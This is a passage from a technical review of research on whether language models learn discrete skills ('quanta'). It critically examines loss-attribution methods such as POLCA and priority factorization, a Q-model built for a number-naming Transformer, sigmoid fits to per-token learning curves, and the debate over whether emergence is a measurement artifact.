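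Rare skills would be missing in any case, because each English cluster had to contain at least 300 tokens, or 2.4% of the sample. If each token depended on a single quantum, and the quanta's frequencies followed the power law that Michaud and colleagues inferred for Pythia ($\alpha = 0.083$), only the three most common quanta would be frequent enough to form a cluster.

### How much depends on the directions

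The projected losses depend on the basis as well as on what the model learned. In the example above, the token with gradient $(1,-2)$ has effects of −0.067 and +0.067 along the two weights. If the basis is rotated by 45 degrees, the effects are +0.050 and −0.050. If one direction points along the update, both effects are zero and the conflict disappears. The total is the same in each basis, so the loss alone doesn't determine which split is right.

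Random directions produced a cluster with 90% carries, better than LCA and not far below the 97% from the Hessian directions. This suggests that tokens requiring a carry have similar gradients over training, and that this similarity appears along many directions. The directions themselves therefore don't need to correspond to skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that larger experiments could use a basis that is easier to compute. But only 3% of the clusters from random directions had hidden breakthroughs, so the evidence for late, sudden learning depends much more on the basis than the evidence for a carrying skill does.

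The case for Hessian directions comes partly from *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), which reported that the gradient quickly moves into the space spanned by the Hessian's top few eigenvectors, and that this space changes slowly. It suggested that most learning might happen there. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024), Song, Ahn and Yun tested this by restricting updates to that space, using as many eigenvectors as the task had classes. In two small image classifiers and a small transformer, the training loss stopped falling. When they instead removed the part of each update that lay in that space, training worked as well as before, even though that part made up most of the update.

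Song and colleagues trace this mainly to noise from small batches. The loss can be pictured as a narrow valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Noise keeps pushing the weights slightly up the sides, where the gradient points almost entirely across the valley, but progress comes from moving along the floor. When the researchers used the full dataset for every update, the gradient quickly stopped pointing along the steep directions. Restricting updates to the steep directions also stopped progress with momentum and with Adam. *BSFA* (2025) similarly found that changing the size of updates in the steep directions mostly affected stability, while changing it in the remaining directions markedly affected training speed.

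Oscillation across the valley could create false progress in a projected loss. Suppose the loss along one direction is $500x^2$, and the weights jump from $x = 0.01$ to $x = -0.01$. The loss is the same at both points because the first-order term of −0.2 and the curvature term of 0.2 cancel, so an error in estimating a token's curvature would look like learning. Kangaslahti and colleagues, citing Song and colleagues, discard directions along which the mean loss rose. They argue that the directions they add later include more stable, long-term movement. If their curves are nearly the same with and without the curvature term, as they say, such oscillation can't have contributed much in the arithmetic run.

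They consider the best basis an open question. A Hessian eigenvector may mix several concepts, and directions that aren't at right angles might separate them better. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) instead learns its directions, choosing them so that a few are enough to reconstruct each example's gradient.

### Whether a hidden breakthrough is a sudden change in the model

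Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that learning typically involves a series of breakthroughs, and that a breakthrough suggests a discrete concept that the model either knows or doesn't. Their measure of hidden breakthroughs is too weak to establish this, because it sets no minimum for the size or steepness of a change. Even a smoothly declining curve has a point where the formula's value is largest. If noise placed a cluster's points at random across the 10,000 updates, they would average around update 5,000, and the cluster would count as having a hidden breakthrough. As printed, the formula also marks the end of a drop, where the falling curve levels off most sharply, rather than the start.

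Squared gradients don't measure changes in loss, yet 28% of their clusters in the table met the definition, which suggests that the measure is only loosely tied to learning. Kangaslahti and colleagues suspect that the high rates come mostly from how they built the basis. Fitting an S-shaped curve to each projected loss, as other researchers have done for token losses, would show how long a drop lasted as well as when it happened.

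Even a clear drop along one direction can come from steady learning. Suppose a model's two weights move at constant speed around a quarter of a circle, starting along the first axis and ending along the second, while its loss falls at a constant rate. Along the second axis, only 6% of the fall in projected loss happens in the first third of the run, and 61% happens in the last third. Learning therefore seems to speed up late in the run, although the model improves at a constant rate. Real training paths also curve, and POLCA's directions stay fixed.

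Kangaslahti and colleagues accept that a breakthrough may not follow a single direction throughout training. They defend using straight directions by citing research on lines between checkpoints in weight space. Late in training, the loss is convex along the line between two checkpoints with similar capabilities, and models sampled from such lines broadly improve on the originals. This is evidence that straight lines between whole models are meaningful, but it doesn't show that a particular eigenvector corresponds to one skill.

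Minniti and colleagues caution that a sudden drop in loss shared by several tokens could also come from more than one computation. In the arithmetic experiment, carrying into the tens place and carrying into the hundreds place could be separate mechanisms that develop at the same time.

A more direct test would be to move the trained model's weights back along the carrying direction and check whether the model stops carrying but can still add digits that don't need a carry. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that the directions could help locate the mechanism behind a breakthrough, but they don't report such an experiment.

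## Recovering skills from a small Transformer that names numbers

Like Kangaslahti and colleagues, Minniti and colleagues look for predictions that improve at the same times during training. They estimate how much the updates between checkpoints lower the loss on each prediction, and treat each group of predictions that improve together as a candidate quantum. They test this on a very small Transformer that learns to write numbers in words, a task whose rules are known.

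### Demand and conditional complexity

The method starts from an example's *priority*, which is the first-order fall in its loss under the whole update. For plain gradient descent, with $\bar g$ as the mean gradient,

$$P_i = \eta\, g_i\cdot\bar g = -\sum_j E_{ij}.$$

Priority is therefore minus the row sum of the effect matrix, so a positive priority means that the loss fell.

Minniti and colleagues use the same inner products to predict the order in which a model learns quanta. Suppose a model lacks quantum $q$. The *demand* $p_q$ is the fraction of examples that need it. Let $v$ be the direction in weight space that builds $q$, and let $s_q$ be the average strength with which the examples that need $q$ push the weights along $v$. If the other examples have no net effect along $v$, one update moves the weights a distance $\eta\,p_q s_q$ in that direction. If $q$ becomes reliable after a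 distance $d_q$, the number of updates needed is about

$$T_q \approx \frac{d_q}{\eta\,p_q s_q} = \frac{\kappa_q}{\eta\,p_q}, \qquad \kappa_q = \frac{d_q}{s_q}.$$

The ratio $\kappa_q$ is the conditional complexity of $q$. It is conditional because the distance and the strength of the push both depend on what the model has already learned. The model should next learn the quantum with the largest $p_q/\kappa_q$ among those whose prerequisites it has already learned.

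For example, suppose 10% of examples need skill A, 30% need B and 8% need C, and their complexities are 1, 6 and 1. The ratios of frequency to complexity are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.08, so the model learns A first. If nothing else changed, it would learn C next. But if learning A reduces B's complexity from 6 to 2, B's ratio rises to 0.15 and the model learns B before C.

The derivation treats $s_q$ as constant while the model learns the skill, which is unrealistic. In the simplified model of Nam and colleagues, learning speeds up as a skill grows stronger. Even so, the time for a skill to reach half its final strength $S$ from a starting strength $R_0$ is

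$$T = \frac{\ln(S/R_0-1)}{2\,\eta\,p\,\mathcal{B}^2 S},$$

which is still inversely proportional to demand. All the other terms except the learning rate make up the complexity. $\mathcal{B}$ is the constant that Nam and colleagues fitted to a network learning a single parity task. They found $\mathcal{B}^2 = 1/22$, so having to discover the parity made learning 22 times slower than in a model with the parity built in.

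The predicted dependence on demand applies to plain gradient descent, and is weaker with Adam, as Liu and colleagues found.

### Order of learning in hierarchical sparse parity

To test the predicted order, Minniti and colleagues built *hierarchical sparse parity*, a version of multitask sparse parity whose tasks form trees. The answer to a root task is the parity of two particular bits. The answer to any other task is the NAND of its parent's answer and the parity of two bits of its own. The network receives all the bits, an arbitrary label for the task and the correct answer, but no information about the trees.

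The first experiment, described earlier, had 64 parity tasks whose losses dropped at different times, so the mean loss fell smoothly. All 64 were root tasks, with frequencies inversely proportional to their rank. The rank correlation between a task's frequency and the time the network took to learn it was −0.80. A value of −1 would mean that the network learned the tasks strictly in order from most to least frequent.

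This was the strongest result of five similar runs. Two new random initialisations gave −0.77 and −0.71, and two new assignments of frequencies to tasks gave −0.71 and −0.63. Every task was a parity of two bits, so rule length can't explain the remaining variation. Minniti and colleagues suggest that overlap between the tasks' bits contributes.

A second experiment, with 60 tasks in deeper trees, gave a closer match. Learning time was roughly proportional to frequency to the power −0.98, and frequency alone explained 91% of the variation in the fit. Each additional level in a tree lengthened learning by an estimated 14%, but including depth raised this figure only to 93%. Conditional complexity therefore had a small effect here, if depth is a fair measure of it.

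The trees also didn't determine which tasks the network learned first. Minniti and colleagues compared parents and children in two-level trees and varied how often each appeared. When a child task was 1.1 times as frequent as its parent, the network never learned the child first in 96 comparisons. At twice the frequency it did so 7 times, and at five times the frequency, 73 times. A network can evidently learn the combined rule directly if that rule is common enough. The quanta a model acquires may therefore depend on the mix of training data, even when the tasks stay the same.

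Some results don't fit well with the idea that a model learns a quantum once and then keeps it. In larger experiments on scaling laws, networks sometimes forgot tasks they had learned, then recovered them with further training. In the experiment with composed tasks described earlier, the network first solved the highlighted task perfectly at update 11,400, but the parity that this task shared with seven others didn't meet the criterion for being learned until update 12,550. The network may have learned the shared parity at different times for different tasks.

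An abrupt drop in loss also doesn't require an abrupt change in the network. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied the long period of flat loss before a network solves a sparse parity task. If the network were searching at random, some runs would succeed almost immediately, but none of a million random trials did. Convergence times also depended much more on the initial weights than on the examples drawn afterwards. The paper shows that gradient descent gradually strengthens the weights on the relevant bits throughout the flat period, although the loss barely changes.

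Priority estimates a change in loss, so it stays small during such a period. A method based on priority will date a skill to when its effect on the loss becomes visible, which may be long after the network began to build it.

### From 300 numbers to tables of priorities

English number names use a small set of words and a few rules for combining them, so checking what a recovered skill does is fairly easy. Naming numbers is still hard to learn from few examples. In *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization* (2016), Gorman and Sproat trained two recurrent networks on 300 Russian numbers, and both named fewer than 0.1% of 1,000 test numbers correctly. When trained on 9,000 examples, both named more than 99% correctly.

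But high accuracy may not mean that a network has learned the rule. In *Boring Problems Are Sometimes the Most Interesting*, Sproat (2022) argues that networks trained on thousands of examples only learn to approximate it. They can still occasionally read 100,000 as "ten thousand".

Minniti and colleagues also used 300 training numbers of one to six digits. Their Transformer had three layers and 29,196 parameters. It read a number's digits and predicted its name word by word, followed by an end marker. For 346, it had to predict "three", "hundred", "forty", "six" and the end marker.

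Training took 5,000 gradient steps, each computed from all 300 numbers. Using every number in each step removes the noise from small batches and avoids having to divide an Adam step among examples.

Next, the researchers calculated a separate priority for each layer's weights. For layer $\ell$, prediction $i$ and the interval $t$ between two checkpoints,

$$P_\ell(i,t) \approx \Lambda_t\; g_i^{(\ell)}\cdot \bar g^{(\ell)},$$

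where $g_i^{(\ell)}$ and $\bar g^{(\ell)}$ contain only the gradient entries for that layer, and $\Lambda_t$ is the sum of the learning rates over the interval. The result is a table for each layer, with a row for each prediction and a column for each interval. Like POLCA, this calculation splits a loss change among parts of weight space, but the parts are whole layers instead of directions chosen from the curvature.

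Using a single pair of gradients for all the updates in an interval can produce large errors when a loss is changing quickly. If a token's loss halves every 10 updates and the gradient comes from the start of a 25-update interval, the loss falls by 82% of its starting value, but the estimated fall is about 173%. The errors are likely to be greatest when the model is learning fastest, which is also when the timing matters most.

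### Splitting a table into skills

The *binary-temporal factorization* approximates each layer's table as a sum of a few simple patterns:

$$P_\ell(i,t) \approx \sum_q a_q(i)\,\rho_q(t) + R_\ell(i,t).$$

Each pattern, or factor, is a candidate quantum. The membership $a_q(i)$ is 1 if prediction $i$ uses the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. The time course $\rho_q(t)$, which can't be negative, is how much the candidate lowers its members' losses in interval $t$. The remainder $R_\ell$ is what the factors don't explain.

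The algorithm finds one factor at a time by alternating between two steps. With the time course held fixed, a prediction becomes a member if subtracting the time course from its row makes the sum of the row's squares smaller. This happens when

$$2\sum_t R(i,t)\,\rho(t) > \sum_t \rho(t)^2 .$$

The algorithm then holds the members fixed and sets the new time course to the average of their rows, with any negative entry replaced by zero. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, or at most 40 times. It does this from four starting points, keeps the factor that leaves the smallest error, and subtracts that factor from the table before looking for the next.

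The table below gives made-up priorities, in hundredths of a nat, for four predictions over three intervals. Suppose that both predictions of "forty" need a skill for naming the tens digit, and that "six" and the second "forty" need a skill for continuing a name after "hundred".

| Prediction | Priorities | Member of first factor? | Remainder after round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| "forty" in 46 | 1, 6, 0 | yes | 0, 0, −1.5 |
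| "forty" in 346 | 1, 6, 3 | yes | 0, 0, 1.5 |
| "six" in 306 | 0, 0, 3 | no | 0, 0, 3 |
| "seven" in 7 | 0, −1, 0 | no | 0, −1, 0 |

One of the four starting points is the average of all the rows, here (0.5, 2.75, 1.5). The squares of its entries add up to about 10.1. The left side of the membership rule is 34 for the first row, 43 for the second, 9 for the third and −5.5 for the fourth, so only the first two predictions become members. Averaging their rows gives a new time course of (1, 6, 1.5). Applying the rule again leaves the membership unchanged, so the round ends.

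The squares of the original entries add up to 93, and the squares of the remainder add up to 14.5, so the first factor explains 84% of the total. A second round gives a factor that explains another 11%. Its time course is (0, 0, 2.25), and it is shared by "forty" in 346 and "six" in 306. Any third factor would explain less than 1%.

"Forty" in 346 belongs to both factors, so this method can handle polygenic predictions that QDG would have to assign to one group. But the recovered time courses are not quite right. In the last interval, the first includes an improvement of 1.5 that belongs to the other skill, because the algorithm averages the two "forty" rows before it has found that skill. The increase in loss on "seven" stays in the remainder, since a nonnegative factor can't represent an increase in loss.

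Two unrelated skills with the same ratio of demand to complexity should be learned at about the same time. If they also act through the same layer, the factorization may well wrongly combine them.

### How well the candidates fit

Minniti and colleagues stopped adding factors to a layer when the next one would explain less than 3% of the layer's original squared total. This left 13 candidates, five in the first layer and four in each of the others. A 1% threshold gave 22 candidates. The number of quanta therefore depends on a setting the researchers chose, much as the number of clusters in QDG does.

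On held-out numbers, the 13 candidates explained 53% of the squared total in each of the first two layers and 45% in the third. The researchers also fitted the same number of unrestricted factors, which allowed partial membership and negative values. These explained 79%, 75% and 78%. The factorization assumes discreteness, and it fits much worse than the unrestricted version. Because the comparison removes both restrictions at once, it can't show how much of the difference in fit comes from requiring yes-or-no membership.

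Negative priorities made up about 20% of the total size of the priorities in every layer of this network. Small-batch noise can't be the cause, since each update used the whole training set. Some of the harm may arise because held-out numbers need combinations that the 300 training numbers don't cover. An update could also raise a prediction's loss through one layer while lowering it through another. Either way, the factorization leaves out part of the evidence about how skills interfere with one another.

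The time courses can have any nonnegative shape, so the method doesn't force learning to be sudden. Three candidates gained nearly all their total priority in the first interval between saved checkpoints, so the measurements can't show how quickly or in what order the model learned them. The others formed separate bands between about updates 250 and 1,500.

The candidates' average progress had a correlation of 0.991 with the fall in held-out loss. This is weak evidence for the particular groups, because priorities are themselves estimates of falls in loss, and because any two curves that rise and level off at similar times will be strongly correlated.

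Minniti and colleagues also checked whether the candidates appeared in the predicted order. They estimated demand for each candidate from the share of predictions that used it. They estimated its complexity from the effective number of groups of MLP weights that changed while the model learned it. They call this complexity measure a simple proxy because it doesn't measure how much harder the skill would have been to learn without its prerequisites.

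| Threshold for adding a factor | Correlation of learning time with complexity | Correlation of learning time with demand divided by complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.68 | −0.77 |
| 3% | 0.81 | −0.78 |
| 5% | 0.87 | −0.74 |

All the correlations have the predicted sign. But at the two higher thresholds, complexity alone predicted the order slightly better than the ratio did, so these results don't establish that both parts of the theory are needed. The three rows are not independent tests, because they come from the same training run and reuse the same priorities.

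### A working model built from the candidates

To test whether the 13 candidates could produce the Transformer's behaviour, Minniti and colleagues built a second network from them, which they call a *Q-model*. Each candidate has a gate, which determines whether it is active for a given prediction, and three *writers*. Each writer can add a variable amount of one fixed direction to the activations. Attention supplies the gates and writers with information from earlier in the text.

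The researchers trained the gates to match the memberships from the factorization. They trained the rest of the Q-model to reproduce the Transformer's final predictions and the changes each layer made to the activations at 200 checkpoints. Training also selected four connections, each carrying one candidate's output to another candidate in a later layer.

The Q-model has 35.7% as many parameters as the Transformer. Given the correct words so far, the two networks chose the same next word for 84.7% of held-out predictions. High agreement was to be expected because both were usually right. The Transformer's accuracy was 93.1% and the Q-model's 86.3%, so two networks with these accuracies and unrelated errors would have agreed on at least 80%. When each network had to write a complete number name without being given the correct earlier words, the Transformer was right for 70.3% of the numbers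 and the Q-model for 45.7%. Training another Q-model with randomly shuffled memberships would show how much of the agreement depends on having found the right groups.

To label the gates and writers, the researchers compiled a list of properties, such as the current word, the preceding word and the number of digits in the input. For each gate and writer, they used one set of predictions to choose the one or two properties that described it best, then scored that description on another set. The score was F1, which combines how often the description applies when the gate or writer is active with how often the gate or writer is active when the description applies. A perfect match scores 1.

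Of the 39 writers, 23 had an F1 score above 0.7 on predictions where their candidate was active. Only 6 of the 13 gates reached 0.7, even though they are the parts meant to represent the quanta. F1 also depends on how common a property is, so a component that was always active would score 0.7 on any property present in 54% of the predictions.

The example of 346 shows that some labels fit loosely. When the Q-model predicts "forty", five candidates are active, but only three contribute anything through their writers. One of these three has "unit word" as its best label, although "forty" is a word for tens. The other two are in different layers but have the same label. The factorization treats each layer separately, so a skill that uses several layers can appear as several candidates, and the 13 candidates may represent fewer than 13 skills.

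Minniti and colleagues tested the connections between candidates by deleting all four at once, which lowered the Q-model's accuracy by 8 percentage points. Replacing the messages with matched ones from other examples lowered it by 2.5 points. Both tests show that the Q-model uses these connections, but not that the original Transformer contains them, because the researchers made no corresponding changes to the Transformer. They state that the connections are not a unique description of the Transformer's circuit, and that it remains to be seen whether refitting the Q-model would produce the same ones.

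No writer represented zeros inside a number well. The best scored between 0.12 and 0.25, depending on the zero's place. The Transformer made its largest errors on numbers such as 3,002, so it may not have learned a reliable rule for skipping empty places. Alternatively, it may handle zeros through several components that no single writer captures.

Because of this gap, the researchers ran a separate experiment. They wrote a program for naming numbers, trained a new Q-model with the program's structure, and used that model's internal outputs as extra training targets for a ten-layer Transformer. The Transformer's accuracy on complete names rose from 84.9% to 94.7%, but the skills came from the program and were not recovered from a network.

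### Applying the method to ordinary text

Minniti and colleagues have not tested the method on natural language. Calculating the priorities would probably not be the main obstacle. For three layers and 200 checkpoints, the forward-mode calculation described earlier would need 600 passes over the text. Each checkpoint would also need the training gradient or, for a model trained with Adam, the actual change in the weights.

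Results for ordinary text would be harder to check because it has no comparable list of relevant properties. For number naming, the researchers knew a short list of such properties, and the candidates' labels came from it. The best available check for ordinary text may be whether the same groups of tokens appear in separate training runs. Minniti and colleagues say this test is necessary for less structured tasks, but their number-naming candidates all come from a single run.

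## Loss curves of a million tokens, and whether each token is learned suddenly

Under the quanta hypothesis, the loss on a monogenic token should stay nearly flat, drop when the model learns the relevant quantum, and then flatten again. Researchers can look for this pattern in ordinary text, without knowing what the skills are, by recording each token's loss at many checkpoints. Pingjie Wang, Peiru Yang and colleagues did so in more than 110 training runs for *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, and concluded that most of what a model learns about a token comes in one short interval.

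### Fitting one drop to each token

The researchers tested the idea along three axes, using text that included Chinese, English, mathematics and code:

- training time, in one run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens
- amount of data, in 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model on 1 to 35 billion tokens
- model size, in 60 runs of models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens each

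All of these were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Along the last two axes, a token's curve joins losses from separate runs, so a sudden drop is a large difference in loss between neighbouring runs.

The researchers fitted each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$\ell_i(a)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\left[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)\big)\right],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

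Here $a$ is the position along the axis, such as the number of updates so far. The *learning time* $\tau_i$ is the point where half the drop has happened, $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop, and $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the loss afterwards. The middle 80% of the drop takes about $4.4/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the *sharpness*. Suppose a token's loss falls from 4 nats to 1, with a learning time of 20,000 updates and a sharpness of 0.002 per update. The loss is then 3.7 at update 18,900, 2.5 at update 20,000 and 1.3 at update 21,100. For tokens whose loss rises, $\Delta_i$ is negative.

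The median drop in ordinary text was 0.815. If the losses are in nats, such a drop multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.3, for example from 0.3 to 0.68. This is modest compared with the drops in an artificial task that the researchers used as a check, in which a small Transformer evaluated arithmetic expressions modulo 23 and only the final answer counted towards the loss. Guessing evenly among the 23 possible answers gives a loss of about 3.1 nats, and the loss on most answers started near that level and ended near zero. The arithmetic answers therefore fit the idea of a skill that the model either has or lacks much better than the typical token of ordinary text does.

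### Rebuilding the slope of the mean loss

Each sigmoid has a slope that is close to zero except around the learning time, where it forms a bump called the *learning pulse*:

$$-\frac{d\ell_i}{da}\approx\Delta_i\lambda_i\,\sigma(z_i)\big(1-\sigma(z_i)\big),\qquad z_i=\lambda_i(a-\tau_i).$$

The area under the bump is the size of the drop, and the average of all the bumps is the rate at which the mean loss falls. To separate the timing of the drops from their shape, the researchers shifted every pulse so that its centre was at zero and averaged them into one shared pulse $g$. They then combined it with the distribution of learning times, $p(\tau)$:

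$$-\frac{dL}{da}\approx\int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau .$$

If the pulses are narrow, the mean loss falls at a rate close to the density of learning times multiplied by the average drop. For example, if 2% of tokens have learning times between updates 20,000 and 21,000, and their losses drop by 0.8 on average, the mean loss falls by about 0.016 over that interval.

In the main run, the number of tokens fell with later learning times, roughly following a power law. The average pulse was similar across 40 groups of tokens with different learning times. On this account, the mean loss falls more slowly late in training because the model is learning fewer tokens at a time, while each still takes about as long to learn as earlier ones.

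The rebuilt slope closely matched the measured slope on all three axes. The researchers repeated the analysis on an ordinary Transformer with 19 million parameters, using four combinations of training data and tokenizer. The rebuilt slope explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the measured slope. These percentages describe the fit to the average over all tokens, and that fit can be very good even if the fits to individual tokens are poor.

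The match also doesn't require learning to be sudden. If every token's loss followed the same gentle curve throughout training, all the tokens would have the same learning time, the shared pulse would be as wide as the whole run, and the formula would reproduce the slope exactly. Evidence for sudden learning therefore has to come from the widths of individual pulses. The researchers report that the average pulse in each of seven kinds of text had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average, but the averages would also agree if individual tokens differed greatly and every kind of text contained the same mixture of sharp and gradual drops.

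The similar widths are surprising. In the simplified model of Nam and colleagues, a skill that is ten times rarer has a learning curve stretched by a factor of ten, so late drops should be much wider than early ones. Adam may partly explain why they aren't. *Physics of Skill Learning* described how a rare skill can get full-size updates once the model has learned the common ones, which would let late skills develop about as quickly as early ones. Measurement error could also make the widths similar, since a chance fall between two neighbouring checkpoints looks equally sharp whenever it happens.

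### Tokens without a clear drop

The researchers sorted tokens into several groups, including "unlearned" ones, but didn't report how many tokens in ordinary text were never learned or were fitted badly. In the arithmetic task, they compared two runs with different mixtures of easy and hard expressions, and only 5,955 of 10,000 test answers had a learning time within the measured range in both.

For ordinary text, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, give some idea of how common the different patterns are. They continued training TinyLlama, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. They measured the losses on about 320,000 validation tokens after every billion training tokens:

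| Pattern | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Loss stayed low | 51% |
| Loss fell notably | 26% |
| Loss rose | 12% |
| Loss stayed high | 11% |

Many losses in the two steady groups also fluctuated a lot. These shares would be different for a model trained from scratch, since TinyLlama had already learned many of the tokens. But they show why fitting a sigmoid can be misleading. A sigmoid fitted to a loss that only fluctuates still gives a learning time, and $p(\tau)$ counts that time as much as one from a token whose loss dropped a lot.

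*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* disagrees more directly with the sigmoid account. It reports that token losses in OLMo-2 models were noisy and had no obvious shared form, but that power laws approximated a substantial fraction of them well. The familiar smooth law for the mean loss appeared only after averaging over enough tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues had rejected the idea that individual token losses follow power laws, partly based on selected examples.

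Both kinds of curve may fit a noisy loss reasonably well. A fair comparison would fit both to the same tokens and test their predictions at checkpoints left out of the fit. It would also need to penalize the sigmoid for having four parameters, one more than a power law with a floor.

The two descriptions differ most after the main drop, when a sigmoid levels off but a power law keeps falling slowly. Liu and colleagues attribute the slow fall of the mean loss to the way models convert logits into probabilities. Their account implies that models also improve slowly on tokens they already predict fairly well, and forcing every curve to end in a plateau could hide that improvement. In the arithmetic task, however, changing the mixture of difficulties changed the shape of the mean loss, which fell almost in a straight line when there were equal numbers of expressions at each length. The distribution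 of difficulties can therefore matter a great deal, at least when each example has one clear answer.

### Agreement between training runs

If a drop in a token's loss reflects something the model learned, it should happen at a similar point when training starts from different random weights. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared three runs and found that the losses on the same tokens fell at similar times and in similar ways. But they show this only for representative tokens, so the result doesn't establish how often the timing agrees.

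In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with different initial weights and data order each time. They followed the losses on a million tokens of unseen text through 222 checkpoints and found that sudden rises and falls were often surprisingly consistent between runs. After the first 1,000 updates, the token losses in any two runs had a correlation above 0.95 at the same checkpoint. This correlation mostly shows that the same tokens were hard in every run. It could be high even if the drops happened at different times, because some tokens, such as common punctuation, are easy to predict in every run.

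In earlier work, Chang and Bergen had fitted sigmoids to the average loss on each word. Chang and colleagues instead fitted a flexible smooth curve to the loss on each individual token, because these losses were less stable than the averages and some had both peaks and dips. They defined a token's *age of acquisition* as the first point where its curve crosses the midpoint between the loss from random guessing and the curve's minimum.

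That definition assigns a date whether learning is gradual or sudden, and the date may have little to do with the context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of about 15.6 bits. A word that makes up 3% of the text has a loss of about 5 bits once the model has learned its overall frequency. By then, the model has passed the halfway point without learning anything about when the word appears.

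The runs also went through stages. The models' predictions were closest to word frequencies at around update 1,000, and later came closest to predictions based on the preceding one, two, three and then four tokens. The loss on a single token could change at several of these stages. Chang and colleagues describe the rest of training as gradual refinement of less likely predictions, which is hard to reduce to one event per token.

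Naomi Saphra, one of the researchers behind POLCA, pointed out that noise between runs could also explain some of the drops that Michaud and colleagues saw when comparing Pythia models of different sizes. Michaud has since checked several runs of Pythia-160M with different random seeds. Many drops that had looked sudden turned out to be partial progress that depended on the seed, while others stayed sharp.

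Dependence on the seed doesn't rule out discrete skills. Suppose a model of this size is only just large enough to learn some skill, and two runs out of five learn it. The average over the runs would show partial progress, although each run had learned the skill completely or not at all. Partial progress within a single run is harder to explain with discrete skills, unless predicting the token takes several skills and the run has learned only some of them.

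### Choosing training text by learning time

Wang, Yang and colleagues also used learning times to change what a model trains on. They trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated the learning times of a billion candidate tokens. They ranked passages by the fraction of their tokens with learning times between updates 2,000 and 3,800, then continued training from update 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

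In the arithmetic task, they could target examples more precisely. Moving 10 percentage points of the training mixture to examples with learning times just after the current checkpoint made the model reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, with the largest gain late in training. The drops in loss came earlier but were no sharper. At each stage of training, the most useful examples were those with learning times near that stage.

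Learning times therefore contain useful information about what a model can learn next. But the intervention would also work if those tokens improved gradually, as long as they improved faster than others during the chosen interval. The researchers also predicted each passage's future progress with a power law instead of a sigmoid. Training on the passages predicted to improve most reached a given validation loss about 1.12 times as fast, a similar gain.

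### Whether the choice of metric makes learning look sudden

A change can also look sudden because of how researchers measure it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many abilities seem to appear abruptly because the score gives no credit for partial progress. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and a model's probability of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. If the tokens are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The average token loss falls much more evenly, from 0.69 nats to 0.36 to 0.11.

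Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, add evidence that benchmark performance improves smoothly. They found that, for a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in the training budget. Models could still learn discrete skills suddenly, because benchmark accuracy averages over many questions.

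Schaeffer and colleagues' argument applies less well to token losses, because a token's loss falls with any increase in the correct token's probability. The logarithm still affects the shape of the curve, but it doesn't produce a plateau followed by a drop. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and the correct one's logit grows at a steady rate relative to the other's, the loss falls almost in a straight line while the correct token is unlikely, then levels off as it becomes likely. An initial plateau therefore needs another explanation, possibly the slow strengthening of weights that Barak and colleagues found in sparse parity.

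Michaud still explains tokens whose loss falls smoothly as polygenic, but he worries that this adds epicycles to the theory, meaning complications that keep it consistent with observations.

A weaker hypothesis is that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge, whether or not most token losses drop suddenly. Both the sharp and the smooth curves are compatible with this hypothesis, so supporting it requires evidence other than the shape of each curve. For example, suppose tokens that need only skill A improve at update 2,000, and tokens that need only skill B improve at update 9,000. If the hypothesis is right, a token that needs both skills should improve at those two times and not at others.

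### What a learning time leaves out

Fitting a single sigmoid isn't enough for this test, because a sigmoid has only one drop and a token's loss may have two. Suppose a token's loss falls abruptly by 2 nats at update 4,000 and by another 2 nats at update 6,000. The best-fitting sigmoid is centred at about update 5,000, when the loss wasn't changing. In their theoretical account, Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that a token is learned at roughly the same time as the last pattern it requires. But the largest drop could come earlier, and the fit would then mostly reflect a pattern other than the last.

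Tokens learned at the same time need not share a skill either. If a million tokens were learned evenly across 1,000 distinguishable intervals, each interval would contain 1,000 tokens, and many of these would have nothing in common except when the model learned them. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that, on average, rarer tokens and tokens that need a longer context were learned later, and that code and reasoning were learned later than general text. Two unrelated tokens that are equally rare and need equally long contexts could easily have nearly identical loss curves.

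The effect matrix could help tell such tokens apart. If two tokens improve at the same time because of the same skill, training on either one should usually lower the loss on the other. If they depend on unrelated skills, the matrix entries for the pair should be close to zero, even though both losses are falling. The matrix could also show whether a token's first and second drops in loss come from training on different tokens.

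Attribution at single updates would also show changes that don't appear in a loss curve. If a token's loss is the same at two checkpoints, it may have fallen and risen again in between, or some training tokens may have kept lowering it while others kept raising it. Mircea and colleagues measured how much rises in loss on some tokens cancel falls on others, but the contributions to a single token's loss can also cancel. A row of the effect matrix contains those contributions, so it could show that a model was already learning something useful for a token before that token's loss began to fall.

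## Grouping tokens by how the model responds when they are given more weight

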